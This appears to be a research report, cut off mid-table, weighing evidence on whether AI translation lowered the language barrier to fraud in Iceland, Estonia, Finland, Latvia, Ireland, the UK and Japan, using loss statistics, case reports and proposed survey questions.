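Victim surveys can count fraud that was never reported, but only if they reach people who speak other languages. The evidence from the United States is fairly encouraging. In *Neighborhood Immigrant Concentration, Interview Language, and Survey Nonresponse*, Baumer and Xie used restricted data from the National Crime Victimization Survey for 2011 to 2014 and found that people in neighbourhoods with many immigrants took part about as often as people elsewhere. However, the study measured participation in a general crime survey, not how well people remember or recognise fraud.

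In *Immigrant Victimization*, Ballard and Kubrin argue that research on immigrant victims should put language at the centre of its theory, data and methods. The same argument could apply to research on cross-border fraud. No cross-national victim survey appears to have tested whether the language people speak, or how well they know English, predicts their risk of fraud. The study of online identity theft in Europe mentioned earlier came closest, since it compared countries as well as individuals, but its measures of guardianship weren't about language.

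A survey would need only a few more questions to make such a test possible:

1. In which language did the person first contact you, and did the language change later? This would separate fraud in the local language from fraud in English.
2. Which languages do you speak at home, and how well do you read and speak the language of the contact? People who can't read an English scam may be safe from it for that reason alone.
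3. Whom did the person claim to be, and did they claim to live in your country? The language barrier should matter most when the fraudster poses as a local.
4. Did anything about the wording or accent seem odd, and did you notice before or after you paid? The answers would show how often clumsy language still warns people in time.
5. Was the contact a single message, a written conversation or a phone call, and how long did it last? LLMs should have changed these to different degrees.
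6. If you think the person used AI, what made you think so? A cloned voice is better evidence than a vague suspicion, and neither is the same as a translated message.
7. Did you report it, to whom and in which language? With this answer, researchers could correct official counts for changes in the reporting rate.

The survey should put the first five questions to everyone who remembers a fraud attempt, including those who lost nothing. Suppose 300 Estonians remember a scam in Estonian and 1,200 remember one in English, and six people in each group lost money. Data on victims alone would show six for each language, even though the Estonian scams succeeded four times as often per person reached. People may forget scams they ignored, so the survey should ask about attempts over a short period, such as the past month, and about losses over a longer one.

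Such a survey would have to be large. If 2% of people lose money to fraud each year, researchers would need about 3,800 interviews in each of the two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Eurobarometer usually interviews about 1,000 people per country and leaves out Iceland, which isn't in the EU. Researchers could combine several countries or years, but then they couldn't track a single small language from year to year.

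Official complaint forms reach far more victims. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, so adding the first question to its form would produce up to a million answers a year. The answers would still leave out victims who never complain, but they would show for the first time whether the mix of languages among those who do complain is changing.

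## Fraud trends in Iceland, Estonia and Finland

If software has made fraud easier in the languages of small, rich countries, the effect should be easiest to see in places like Iceland, Estonia and Finland, where few foreigners speak the main language and most people bank online. In all three, banks or officials have linked a rise in fraud to fraudsters using the local language fluently. But the figures come from different banks, police forces and industry bodies, and other things that affect fraud changed in the same years.

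### Iceland before LLMs

Iceland's wave of fraud in 2018 and 2019 came before ChatGPT, so it is evidence about machine translation rather than LLMs. The Associated Press story in the Press Herald reports that Landsbankinn, a large commercial bank, counted about six times as many online fraud cases in 2019 as the year before. Police estimated that foreign scammers had taken $13 million in twelve months, or roughly $36 per resident. The energy producer HS Orka had recently lost $1.5 million.

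Both the traces of Google Translate in the emails and their timing suggest that translation software played a part. Fake-manager emails didn't exist in Icelandic workplaces while translation apps were poor. Audur Thorsteinsdóttir, whose youth association warns its member clubs about these emails, said the trick was always the same but the Icelandic kept getting better.

The main alternative explanation is that Iceland lifted its limits on sending money abroad at about the same time. Police said it was as if foreign scammers had been waiting for that day. Icelanders also had little experience of online fraud and unusually high trust in each other. These may explain the size of the wave, but not its timing, since neither was new.

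Good translation and free transfers may each have been of little use without the other. Suppose a bank would have seen 20 cases a year with neither, 30 with good translation alone, 40 with free transfers alone, and 120 with both. Removing good translation would eliminate 80 of the 120 cases, and removing free transfers would eliminate 90. These add up to 170, more than the total rise of 100, so the rise cannot be divided into a share for each cause. The fluency uplift in this example is 80 cases, because transfers were already free when translation improved.

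Frauds in English could help show whether transfer limits or language had been the main obstacle. A fraudster posing as an American business partner needed unrestricted transfers but no Icelandic. If such frauds also rose sixfold, the main obstacle was probably the transfer limits. If they barely rose while frauds by people posing as Icelandic managers multiplied, it was probably language. Landsbankinn's figure combines both kinds of fraud, so it can't be used to make this comparison.

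### Iceland since 2022

More recent Icelandic figures show many more fraud attempts but no clear surge in losses. Landsbankinn's *Five real-life fraud stories* (2025) reports that the bank received more fraud notifications in the first five months of 2025 than in all of 2024, a record year, but that losses did not grow in line with them. One of the five victims lost ISK 3 million (over $20,000) to a caller who spoke English and claimed to work for Microsoft. Speaking good Icelandic would have helped this caller little, since people expect Microsoft to employ foreigners.

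According to Arion Bank (2026), the Central Bank of Iceland put total payment fraud in 2024 at around ISK 1 billion, considerably more than in previous years. But Arion's customers have lost less each year since 2023. Arion credits its fraud analysis, customer education and staff. Some fraudsters may also have moved on to customers of other banks.

ISK 1 billion was worth about $7 million in 2024, while the $13 million that police estimated in 2019 was worth about ISK 1.6 billion at the time. The two figures come from different bodies and may cover different frauds, so they don't prove that losses fell. But they don't support the idea that LLMs brought Iceland a larger wave of fraud than the one that came with translation apps. Nor do police figures for part of 2025. The Icelandic Police's *Police warn of repeated attempts at fraud* (2025) puts losses in the capital region, where nearly two-thirds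 of Icelanders live, at around ISK 100 million in two and a half months, or about ISK 480 million a year.

Surveys suggest that fraudsters were already reaching most Icelanders when machine translation was still poor. In Gallup's *Svikastarfsemi* (2025), 73% of respondents said that someone they suspected of fraud had contacted them in the past year, the same share as in 2014. The share contacted by email fell from 52% to 45%, while contact through social media became much more common. Gallup changed the wording between the surveys. It also asked only whether people had received each kind of contact, not how often or in which language, so the results could miss an increase in messages per person or a shift from clumsy English to fluent Icelandic.

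Arion Bank's *Anyone can fall for an online scam* attributes the growth of fraud in Iceland to the disappearance of both capital controls and language barriers. That is a fair explanation for 2019, but the end of capital controls can't explain a rise in 2024, because it had happened years earlier.

### Did Estonia's losses triple?

Estonia's rise in fraud losses came in 2025, when LLMs were in wide use. *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, published by the state cyber agency RIA, says that losses tripled from the year before and that the language barrier had collapsed. It explains that many scams used to be recognizable by poor Estonian grammar or the use of Russian, but scammers now used fluent Estonian.

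The tripling comes from comparing 2025 with an early count for 2024. RIA's *The Cyber Security Yearbook* (2025) put 2024 losses at nearly €8 million, based on police figures. A year later, Jaagup Toompuu, head of the police's fraud unit, gave €15.5 million for 2024 and €30.9 million for 2025 in *Kuidas klienti püütakse ja õnge otsas hoitakse* (2026). By that count, losses doubled. Late reports may explain part of the revision, but the newer count probably also includes more kinds of fraud.

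The number of cases rose by only 9%, from 3,489 to 3,800, while the average loss rose from about €4,450 to €8,120. A falling language barrier could increase the average loss as well as the number of victims, because fluent Estonian could have given fraudsters access to richer people. In *Eesti Panga avalik seminar „KLIKIST KAHJUNI“* (2026), a seminar summary from Estonia's central bank, Toompuu attributes the rise to Estonian-speaking fraudsters who had been trained and had targeted accountants and business owners.

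One such target was the machinery manufacturer Hekotek. Its chief financial officer took a call from someone posing as a health insurance employee, then calls from people claiming to be from a bank and the police. The callers gained control of the CFO's computer and made 52 transfers worth €1.6 million in two hours. The company recovered part of the money but lost over €1 million, more than 3% of the national total for the year.

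### People made the calls

RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025* for now attributes only emails, messages and websites to AI, a narrower role than RIA's explanation suggests. It says real people have made all the scam calls so far, though RIA expects calls from machines in the coming years. Foreign call centres have recruited Estonian speakers, and a single scam now often involves two or three of them, playing for example a health insurance employee, a bank official and a police officer.

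Gangs therefore overcame the language barrier to phone fraud in 2025 by hiring Estonian callers. They could have hired the same people without LLMs, so the fluency uplift in these calls was probably close to zero. Estonian callers also have local knowledge that translation doesn't supply. For example, callers often cited the higher fee for specialist doctors that Estonia introduced in April 2025 and offered the victim a refund.

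The rise also suggests that even a language with only about a million speakers, like Estonian, can be worth hiring callers for. If a gang employed 100 callers at an invented cost of €40,000 each a year, it would spend €4 million, and Estonians lost almost three times that to scam calls in 2025. Gangs may find it harder to recruit callers than to pay them. BB.LV's *Consciously deceiving their own* (2026) describes how journalists from ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, tested the call centres' recruitment themselves.

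Part of the rise among Estonian speakers may be fraud displaced from Estonia's large Russian-speaking minority. The Baltic Times' *SEB successfully stopped over half of all fraud attempts in 2025* (2026), which covers fraud at one large bank, says that scam calls had previously been mostly in Russian. If gangs redirected some of those calls to Estonian speakers without making more calls overall, Estonian speakers would have lost more and Russian speakers less. Displacement is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the national total doubled, but the published figures don't divide victims by language.

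Timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause. Eesti Pank's *Maksepettuste Ülevaade 2025* (2025), the central bank's annual review of payment fraud, puts the total at €13 million in 2023 and €13.5 million in 2024, with fraud by bank transfer falling by 2%. ERR News' *Phone fraud surges in Estonia, experts urge caution and critical thinking* quotes a police official who said that cases and losses held steady in 2024. ChatGPT was available throughout both years. If LLMs became good at Estonian only later, one would expect frauds that rely on text to have grown fastest in 2025.

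In Estonia, fraud that relies on phone calls seems to have grown fastest. Police figures used in RIA's yearbook put 2024 losses at €2.3 million for bank fraud, in which criminals usually phone and pose as bank staff, and €4.8 million for investment fraud. ERR News' *Bank fraud on the rise in Estonia with €6.1 million stolen* (2025) reports €6.1 million in bank fraud for the first eight months of 2025, about four times the 2024 monthly rate. Investment fraud grew by roughly a third in 2025 as a whole. These figures come from several compilers and may not be fully comparable, but the gap between the two growth rates is wide.

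Before the surge, when losses from January to September were still almost €5 million, the Estonian Banking Association said that AI had helped scammers overcome the language barrier (Baltic News, *Estonian Banking Association*). The association may have been right about written scams. But if so, losses did not increase nearly as much when the barrier fell for text as they did after Estonian-speaking callers arrived.

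Estonia's fast digital services make each successful fraud more profitable. Instant payments accounted for €6 million, or 58%, of transfer fraud losses in 2024, and people can approve a payment or take out a loan on their phones within minutes. These services existed before 2025, so they explain the size of the losses better than the sudden rise. Bank defences also affect losses. SEB's customers lost only 10% more in 2025, and 15% fewer of them fell victim, which the bank attributes to better monitoring.

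Losses have since levelled off. *Kelmid petsid Eesti elanikelt poole aastaga välja 13,2 miljonit eurot* (Tähismaa, 2026) reports losses of €13.2 million for the first half of 2026, slightly less than half of the 2025 total, and attributes more than half of the cases to multi-stage phone fraud. ERR News' *Scammers stay one step ahead of state and businesses* adds that scammers were again often targeting older people and Russian speakers, so the use of fluent Estonian evidently hadn't made older people less attractive targets. It also reports that many scammers had gone back to collecting cash.

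### The most that AI-written text could explain

The Estonian Banking Association's *Prevention of fraud* gives figures for 2025 losses by type of fraud, which can be used to set an upper limit on losses due to AI-written text. The table is based on the assumption that such text contributed nothing to scam calls and was essential to every other fraud.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2025 | Most that AI-written text could explain |
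| --- | --- | --- |
| Scam calls | €11.5 million | €0 |
| Investment fraud | €6.3 million | €6.3 million |
| Fraud targeting businesses | €2.7 million | €2.7 million |
| Sales fraud | €1.7 million | €1.7 million |
| Not itemised | about €8.8 million | about €8.8 million |
| Total | about €31 million | about €19.5 million (63%) |

The real share must be far lower than 63%. Investment fraud usually involves a "broker" who talks to the victim for months, and some sellers of non-existent goods are Estonians. Part of the €8.8 million may also come from frauds in which text played no role. Without the €8.8 million, the upper limit falls to €10.7 million, or 35%.

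These limits also compare AI with no fraud at all, when the fraudsters could have used older translation software. If AI multiplies the takings from a group of frauds by g, compared with what the older software would have brought in, the uplift is

U = L × (1 − 1/g),

where L is the actual loss. If LLMs raised takings by a fifth across the full €19.5 million, g is 1.2 and the uplift is about €3.3 million, or 10% of all losses. Even if they doubled the takings, it would be €9.8 million, or 31%. Nobody has measured g for Estonian.

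The limit could be slightly too low because gangs may use LLMs to write scripts for their callers or build the websites they send victims to. But people who speak fluent Estonian don't need a machine to translate a script, so little of this help would count as fluency uplift. The limit also leaves out AI-made video. RIA describes a fake video in which Estonia's president promised investors €870 a week. Such a video needs no human speaker and isn't affected by delays.

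Investment losses grew by about €1.5 million between the early count for 2024 and the association's figure for 2025. Even if AI-written text caused all of that growth, it would explain only about a tenth of the €15.3 million rise in total losses. One case can also change the figure a lot. ERR News' *Scammers getting increasingly sophisticated, €23 million taken in 2025 so far* (2025) mentions a 70-year-old man who lost €650,000, equal to over two-fifths of the growth in investment losses.

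AI-written text probably had more effect on the number of scams than on the money lost. RIA found a record number of scam websites in 2025, and its count of all cyber incidents with an impact rose by 56%, from 6,515 to 10,185. Researchers would attribute a much larger role to AI if they counted incidents instead of financial losses.

### Finland and the choice of outcome

Finance Finland, an industry body, collects figures from banks on how much money criminals tried to take and how much they kept.

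| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempted fraud | €107.2 million | €148 million | +38% |
| Blocked or recovered by banks | €44.3 million | €75.5 million | +70% |
| Lost | €62.9 million | €72.5 million | +15% |
| Share of attempted fraud lost | 59% | 49% | −10 points |

The banks' success explains most of the gap between the 38% and the 15%. If they had stopped the same share as in 2024, Finns would have lost about €87 million in 2025, so the improvement saved them around €14 million. (Other compilers give higher totals for 2024, so the comparison works only within this series.)

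Attempted fraud is a better measure than losses for studying the effect of language, because fluent Finnish can persuade a customer to make a payment but doesn't help that payment get past the bank's monitoring. The term "attempted fraud" is a little misleading, since the figure doesn't include emails that people ignored. Finance Finland describes intercepted phishing as cases in which the money had already left or was about to leave, so most of the €148 million reflects scams that had already deceived someone. Losses are the better measure of how much harm fraud does or how profitable Finland is for a gang.

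However, better monitoring could increase attempted fraud figures even if fraudsters did nothing new. Suppose a bank blocks a €10,000 payment and the victim, still on the phone with the fraudster, tries twice more. If the bank records each try separately, it records €30,000 of attempted fraud, compared with €10,000 if it had let the first payment through.

Niko Saxholm, Finance Finland's head of security, says AI lets criminals mass-produce fake profiles and phishing messages in fluent Finnish. The national cyber security centre, NCSC-FI (2025), writes that criminals can easily use AI to polish a translated message. Both statements are surely true, but neither organisation has published the share of scams written in Finnish or compared it with the share before LLMs.

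Growth hasn't accelerated either. Finance Finland's *Volume of fraud skyrockets in Finland* reports that attempted fraud had already grown by 39% in 2024. LLMs could have caused steady growth in both years, but so could bigger call centres or crime gradually moving online.

In a "safe account" scam, a supposed bank employee typically phones a customer to warn of a suspicious payment and persuades them to move money to a safe account that doesn't exist. Criminals tried to take €38.4 million this way in Finland in 2025, 26% of all attempted fraud, and banks stopped €23.8 million of it. Phishing came to €53.1 million, of which banks stopped €31.2 million. Finance Finland previously counted safe account scams as phishing, so the 2025 phishing figure is comparable with earlier years only if safe account scams are added to it.

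Finance Finland doesn't report who made the calls. They could have come from hired Finnish speakers, as in Estonia. Whether the callers were people or machines matters most for this €38.4 million of the total, but the published figures contain the least information about it.

### Latvia, Ireland and the United Kingdom

Latvia is a good comparison for Estonia because it is a neighbour with a small language, a large Russian-speaking minority and access to the same AI. But its figures for 2025 support opposite conclusions.

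| Country and measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia, losses known to police | €15.5 million | €30.9 million | +99% |
| Latvia, losses known to police | €16 million | €23.8 million | +49% |
| Latvia, losses at the four largest banks | €15.5 million | about €12 million | −23% |
| Latvia, payment fraud according to the central bank | about €11.9 million | €10.7 million | −10% |
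| Ireland, payment fraud | €140.8 million | €179 million | +27% |
| United Kingdom, payment fraud | about £1.23 billion | £1.28 billion | +4% |

The police figures come from BB.LV's *Minus 24 million euros* (2026), which also suggests why they rose while the banks' figures fell. Victims increasingly handed over jewellery and cryptocurrency, and some sold their homes. Much of this would not appear in bank statistics. If gangs responded to better bank monitoring by collecting valuables at the door, the banks' figures would fall while people lost as much as before.

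Phone fraud losses at Latvia's four largest banks fell from €9.1 million to €6.5 million in the year Estonia's phone fraud surged. The banks' loss figures for 2024 are from the Finance Latvia Association's *Krāpšanas gadījumu statistika četrās lielākajās bankās* (2024). The Baltic Times' *Latvia's 4 largest banks managed to prevent scammers from stealing* (2026) reports an average loss of €1 million a month in 2025. The central bank counted 11% more fraudulent payments, though their value fell (RegAlert, 2026).

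A cause common to both countries, such as better LLMs, can't explain why phone fraud at banks fell in Latvia and surged in Estonia. Differences in when gangs found speakers of each language might explain it. ERR News' *SEB* reports that Latvians had been getting scam calls in fluent Latvian since late 2022, more than two years before Estonia's surge. A presentation published by the Saeima, Latvia's parliament, shows that losses at the four banks rose from €12.7 million in 2023 to €15.5 million in 2024. They then fell, so Latvia may have gone through its surge earlier and adapted. This is only one possible reading, since the Latvian police series rose by half in 2025. That series has also stopped climbing. Daily Baltic's *Scammers exploit holiday rush as losses top €18 million* (2026) covers the first ten months of 2026, and at that pace the year would end slightly below 2025.

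Foreign fraudsters have long been able to write to almost everyone in Ireland and Britain in English, so growth in fraud there should mostly reflect causes other than a weaker language barrier. The Central Bank of Ireland reports a 27% rise, more than Finland's 15% rise in losses but less than its 38% rise in attempted fraud. The British figures, reposted in NoCash's *UK* (2026), show growth of only 4%, less than either Finnish figure. Payment fraud in the euro area as a whole rose by 6% between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, according to Kiprinform's *Cyprus reports rise in fraudulent payment transactions in first half of 2025*. Someone could therefore argue that small languages had lost their protection by comparing Finland with Britain, or argue the opposite by comparing it with Ireland.

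Fraud losses per person were about €13 in Finland in 2025, €23 in Estonia and €33 in Ireland. The gap is too uncertain to be evidence that Finnish still protects its speakers. The Irish figure includes card fraud and may include foreign customers of payment firms based in Ireland, while the Finnish figure excludes money that banks recovered.

### Attributing the rises

Officials may be right that the language barrier fell, but that doesn't establish that AI was responsible. The first fluent scams were partly the result of translation apps in Iceland and of scammers hiring fluent speakers in Estonia, so their dates don't reliably show when scammers began using AI.

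Evidence from the three countries also suggests that fraud by text and fraud by speech developed differently. Scammers' written Icelandic was good enough to fool people by 2018, and Estonian losses stayed flat through the first two years of ChatGPT, so LLMs may have done little to improve short scam messages. Phone fraud in Estonian became a serious problem only when gangs found Estonians to make the calls. If machines begin to make convincing calls in these languages, Iceland should be affected more than Estonia, because gangs have already staffed a call centre in Estonian, but there is no sign that they have done so in Icelandic.

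Small countries have few enough fraud cases for one person to read them all. Estonian police recorded 3,800 cases in 2025, which an officer reading 20 files a day could finish in 190 working days. The officer could note what language the fraudster used in each case, whether they wrote or spoke, whom they claimed to be, and whether the victim thought they sounded native. Comparing the results with a sample from 2022 would show whether written fraud in Estonian had grown since ChatGPT's release, or whether nearly all of the growth came from people on the phone.

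## Fraud trends in Japan

Commentators cite Japan more often than any other country as a place where AI has removed the language barrier to fraud. It is rich and has over 120 million people, and few foreigners speak Japanese. Computer Weekly's *Proofpoint bets on APAC growth amid spike in AI-driven threats* describes the language as a former deterrent to attackers. In it, George Lee, a senior vice-president at Proofpoint, says that generative AI has ended badly written emails and that attacks on Japan have jumped within 18 months. Lee also mentions cryptocurrencies, which make it easier for attackers to collect money. Proofpoint reported a 35% rise in BEC attacks on Japan for 2023, but that figure probably came from a small survey, so the claim needs better evidence.

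The earlier profit formula gives a reason for doubt, because in a language with as many speakers as Japanese, AI should mainly have made fraud cheaper rather than possible for the first time.

### Losses by method

People in Japan lost a record ¥325.7 billion (about $2 billion) to fraud in 2025, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Request for Strengthening Countermeasures to Prevent Victimization by Special Fraud* (2026). That is roughly €16 per resident, between Finland's €13 and Estonia's €23, though each country counts different things.

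The total combines "special fraud" with investment and romance fraud that starts on social media. "Special fraud" is the police's term for fraud in which criminals deceive strangers from a distance, mostly by posing as someone else on the phone. Most of the figures below come from *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial Losses from Fraud Soar*. The technical support figures are provisional and come from the National Police Agency's annual cybercrime report, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026).

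| Type of fraud | Cases in 2025 | Losses in 2025 | Change in losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All special fraud | 27,832 | ¥142.3 billion | +98% |
| Fake police officers (part of special fraud) | 11,014 | ¥100.5 billion | not given, but cases more than doubled |
| Fake technical support (part of special fraud) | 1,066 | about ¥1.4 billion | +40% |
| Social-media investment and romance fraud | 15,168 | ¥183.4 billion | +44% |
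| Total | 43,000 | ¥325.7 billion | +64% |

The total excludes money stolen with phished passwords and card details, which other statistics cover. The record losses are weak support for Proofpoint's claim because they came from phone calls and long conversations on social media, while the claim is mainly about emails.

Losses kept growing in 2026. MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026) puts losses to internet-enabled fraud at ¥176 billion in the first half of the year, up 45% from a year earlier. This category overlaps with both parts of the 2025 total, so the figures can't be added together. It also doesn't isolate written fraud, because calls made through apps use the internet too.

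Comparisons with 2026 also need care because the police have changed their categories. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について* (2026) states that special fraud has included social-media investment and romance fraud since April 2026. The new definition alone would raise special fraud losses for 2025 from ¥142.3 billion to ¥325.7 billion.

### The surge in phishing emails

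Proofpoint counted a record 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025. It analysed the 240 million with identifiable senders and found that 81.4% targeted Japanese speakers (The Sun, 2025). Yukimi Sota of Proofpoint Japan said unnatural wording used to give such emails away, but generative AI now helps make them convincing.

The 81.4% amounts to about 195 million emails. The targets of the other 530 million are unknown, so Japan's share of all 770 million could be between 25% and 94%. If one large group that targets Japan is unusually easy to identify, the 81.4% overstates Japan's share.

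The surge also began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. According to Proofpoint, volume began to rise around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. But the largest increase came later, and AI could still have contributed to it. Monthly volume worldwide rose from between 100 and 200 million before 2025 to over 500 million that year.

Reports of phishing in Japan help show when that step occurred. The first figure in the table is from the National Police Agency's *令和６年上半期におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2024). The second is calculated from the annual increase of about 730,000 given in China Daily's *Record $65 million lost in online banking fraud in Japan in 2025* (2026).

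| Period | Phishing reports | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to June 2024 | 633,089 | 106,000 |
| July to December 2024 | about 1,090,000 | 182,000 |
| All of 2025 | 2,454,297 | 205,000 |

The monthly average rose by 72% between the two halves of 2024, then by another 12% in 2025. ChatGPT had been available for well over a year before the jump, so a new phishing kit fits the timing better. Proofpoint's *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* describes a kit in use since at least October 2024 and used to send over 172 million messages in January 2025. Its users probably speak Chinese, since the kit has Chinese labels for its fake Amazon and Rakuten pages. Lime's *Beyond CoGUI* links the kit to a phishing-as-a-service business, which would let many gangs share the same templates.

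The cost of translation hardly matters for campaigns this large. Proofpoint counted about 50 CoGUI campaigns a month, so the average campaign in January 2025 sent roughly 3.4 million messages. Paying a translator €100 per campaign would add about 0.003 cents to the cost of each email. A gang could also copy the wording of genuine Amazon notices for free.

The Chinese-language tool doesn't rule out AI, because a Chinese speaker might use an LLM to write Japanese. The drop in volume that Proofpoint saw at Lunar New Year doesn't rule it out either, because it suggests that the people running the campaigns take that holiday, but not how they write the emails. The stronger evidence against AI as the main cause is that fraudsters were already phishing in Japanese without it. Most of the phishing that Gmail users in Japan received in 2020 was in Japanese, and Proofpoint's report on CoGUI says that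 mass phishing of Japan "is not new". The report doesn't attribute the surge to LLMs, although The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten* has a section headed "LLMs supercharge Japanese phishing".

Criminals also found a new way to profit from stolen passwords. Police say the suspects bought shares in their own accounts, then broke into other people's brokerage accounts, sold the victims' holdings, and used the money to buy the same shares. This drove up the price, and the suspects sold at a profit. The scheme doesn't require money mules. Trades through hijacked accounts totaled about ¥740.8 billion in 2025, but this figure counts both purchases and sales and is not the amount victims lost.

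The scheme grew rapidly between March and May 2025, so it can't explain the jump in late 2024. It may have helped keep volume high afterwards, but only 13% of phishing reports in 2025 concerned emails from senders posing as brokers.

Weak filters may be another cause. Spamhaus, which tracks spam, suggests that phishing emails keep coming from Chinese networks partly because Japanese email providers have been slow to adopt better filtering. Some providers forward the spam, which makes it look more trustworthy to the next filter.

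More phishing didn't lead to larger losses for every type of fraud. Losses from credit card misuse fell by about 9% in 2025, to ¥51 billion. Theft through online banking rose by about 20%, to ¥10.4 billion, but companies accounted for all of the increase. Their losses more than quadrupled to ¥4.7 billion, while individuals' losses fell by roughly a quarter.

Police link the companies' losses to a form of voice phishing that starts with a recorded message. A person then takes over, asks for an email address and sends a phishing link during the call. Police saw no such cases from May to October 2025, but cases surged again in November. Better AI would probably have produced a steadier rise, so this pattern looks more like a few groups stopping and starting.

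There is some direct evidence that criminals in Japan use AI. The Japan Cybercrime Control Center, a non-profit that works with the police, has seen fake text messages that an LLM seems to have written. But in the six AI-related hacking and phishing cases that the National Police Agency lists for 2025, the suspects used AI to write programs or build fake websites. Five of the six cases involved teenagers in Japan, who presumably needed no help with Japanese.

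### Japanese callers abroad

Fake police officers took ¥100.5 billion in 2025, 31% of the total. Cases of this type more than doubled, which accounts for at least four-fifths of the increase in special fraud cases. The calls require fluent Japanese, and gangs often recruited Japanese people to make them.

In May 2025 Cambodian authorities raided a site in Poipet, near the Thai border, and detained 29 Japanese nationals, aged from their teens to their fifties. Police in Japan arrested them when they were flown home on August 20 (The Nation, *Aichi police arrest 29 fraud suspects extradited from Cambodia*, 2025). Kobayashi and Fujie (2025) describe how the site worked in *Japanese nationals lured to scam bases with false promises, controlled through violence*. Chinese supervisors made newcomers memorise manuals, and at the end of each day the callers listened to each other's recordings and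 discussed which lines worked. Many had come to pay off debts. Supervisors beat those who failed or wanted to leave.

Callers earned a small share of the takings, and a larger share for playing a police officer, because that role was difficult. The gang therefore paid extra for the skill that software would have had to replace. It also needed interpreters because its managers and callers didn't share a language. Asia Business Daily's *Japan in Uproar Over Cambodia News* reports that police later arrested two Chinese nationals who had interpreted for and managed the Japanese workers.

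Gangs were recruiting Japanese callers before LLMs. The same article says that police arrested 178 Japanese nationals at 14 sites in Thailand, the Philippines, Cambodia and Vietnam between 2019 and 2024, including 52 at a single site in the Philippines in 2019. Other gangs were themselves Japanese. OCCRP's *Philippines Arrest Senior Member of Japanese Fraud Syndicate* (2026) describes the Luffy Group, whose members posed as Japanese police and finance ministry officials to get into victims' homes and swap their bank cards.

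Some calls began with a recording. A man in his seventies in Okinawa heard a recorded threat to cut off his phone and was told to press 1 for an operator. A person posing as a telecoms official then passed him to a fake police officer, and he lost over ¥30 million in four transfers. As in the fake Interpol calls to Austria, the recording screened out sceptical people, but one Japanese speaker only has to record such a message once.

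The size of the known sites suggests that recruited callers could account for most of these losses. Police believe that the leader of one Cambodian site made ¥5 billion from it. If a typical site took that much in a year, 20 sites would account for almost all of the ¥100.5 billion. At 29 callers each, they would need 580 people, and recruiting that many seems feasible in a country of Japan's size.

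Arrests can't rule out AI callers, because gangs that use machine voices may have no human callers to arrest. But the gang in Poipet probably wouldn't have housed, guarded and paid 29 people if software could have done the job as well for less money. The arrests also don't explain why fake-police cases doubled in 2025. Gangs may have recruited more people, or each call may have become more profitable. Online banking accounted for about 60% of the money that special fraud victims sent by bank transfer. The National Police Agency warns that online banking customers can easily raise their daily limits and that other people are unlikely to notice the payment.

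### Indian call centres that targeted Japan

On May 28, 2025, India's Central Bureau of Investigation raided 19 locations, arrested six people and closed two call centres that had defrauded people in Japan. Victims saw a pop-up in Japanese that warned of a virus and gave a phone number. Those who called reached someone in India who claimed to work for Microsoft or Apple.

This is the most direct evidence that AI helped fraudsters work in a language they hadn't mastered. Microsoft's *Cross-border collaboration* (2025) says the network used generative AI to find potential victims, create pop-ups and translate into Japanese. The National Police Agency lists the same three uses, but its account may not be independent, because Microsoft helped with the investigation and may have supplied the finding.

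The callers' spoken Japanese was much worse. The Week's *Tech support scam CBI busts illegal call centres cheating Japanese citizens* (2025) reports that the CBI had been told it was "unnatural and non-fluent", with Hindi audible in the background. According to Deccan Herald, these clues helped investigators find the call centres. Software could make the pop-ups readable, but the gang still had to use people with poor Japanese for the calls.

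The callers' poor Japanese didn't stop the fraud, however. One man in Nishinomiya lost over ¥20 million after they got into his computer and obtained his banking passwords. Once fraudsters control a victim's computer, they can do much of the rest without talking. Posing as an American company's helpline also made a foreign accent less suspicious.

It is still uncertain how much AI's fluency helped the gang. A pop-up contains only a few lines, which older translation software could probably have translated well enough to frighten people. Neither Microsoft nor the police say when the gang began to use AI, what it used before, or whether it had targeted only English speakers until then. If the gang had targeted only English speakers and switched to Japan when it got an LLM, the evidence that AI's fluency helped would be much stronger.

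Trend Micro's *実例にみる、法人も注意すべきサポート詐欺の攻撃手法* (2023) reports that inquiries to the security company about fake technical support rose from 755 in the second half of 2022 to 2,035 in the first half of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed to this earlier rise, but the inquiries don't show who was behind the scams or how they wrote their pop-ups.

Fake technical support is a small part of fraud in Japan, whatever AI contributed to it. Microsoft counted about 200 people affected by the Indian network, 90% of them over 50. All fake technical support in Japan cost victims about ¥1.4 billion in 2025, or 0.4% of the ¥325.7 billion. Cases fell by 30% that year. Inquiries to a government-backed IT agency about fake virus warnings dropped sharply to 85 in June, the month after the raids, so these two call centres may have been responsible for a large share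 of the warnings.

### Investment and romance fraud

Social-media investment and romance fraud accounts for 56% of the ¥325.7 billion lost. It often begins with an advertisement that misuses a celebrity's photo and continues through weeks of written chat, so it is the type of fraud where AI's fluent Japanese is most likely to help fraudsters substantially. Victims of investment fraud on social media lost an average of ¥12.1 million each.

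Some of the people behind the fraud probably couldn't write Japanese unaided. The National Police Agency traced money from several cases to cryptocurrency accounts in Nigerian names and passed the information to police in Nigeria, who made arrests. Few Nigerians know Japanese, so the fraudsters probably used either translation software or Japanese-speaking partners. But the accounts show only who received the money, and someone else may have written the messages.

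Gangs also recruited native speakers for this work. The Japanese nationals arrested in Southeast Asia included people who took part in romance scams as well as voice phishing. The published figures don't show how much of the ¥183.4 billion these recruits brought in, or whether the quality of the Japanese in chats with victims has improved since ChatGPT's release.

Cases in Japan rose by 48% in 2025. In the United States, where language was much less of an obstacle, investment fraud complaints to IC3 rose by 84% over two years, or about 36% a year. Japan's faster growth could partly reflect a weaker language barrier, but it could also come from differences in reporting or from Japanese gangs expanding.

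### Which explanation fits which part

Reported losses rose by about ¥127 billion in 2025. The table breaks down this rise by type of fraud and also shows phishing, which is not included in the total. The estimate for fake-police fraud assumes that the average loss per case was no higher in 2024 than in 2025.

| Part of the rise | Size | Explanation that fits best | What is still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
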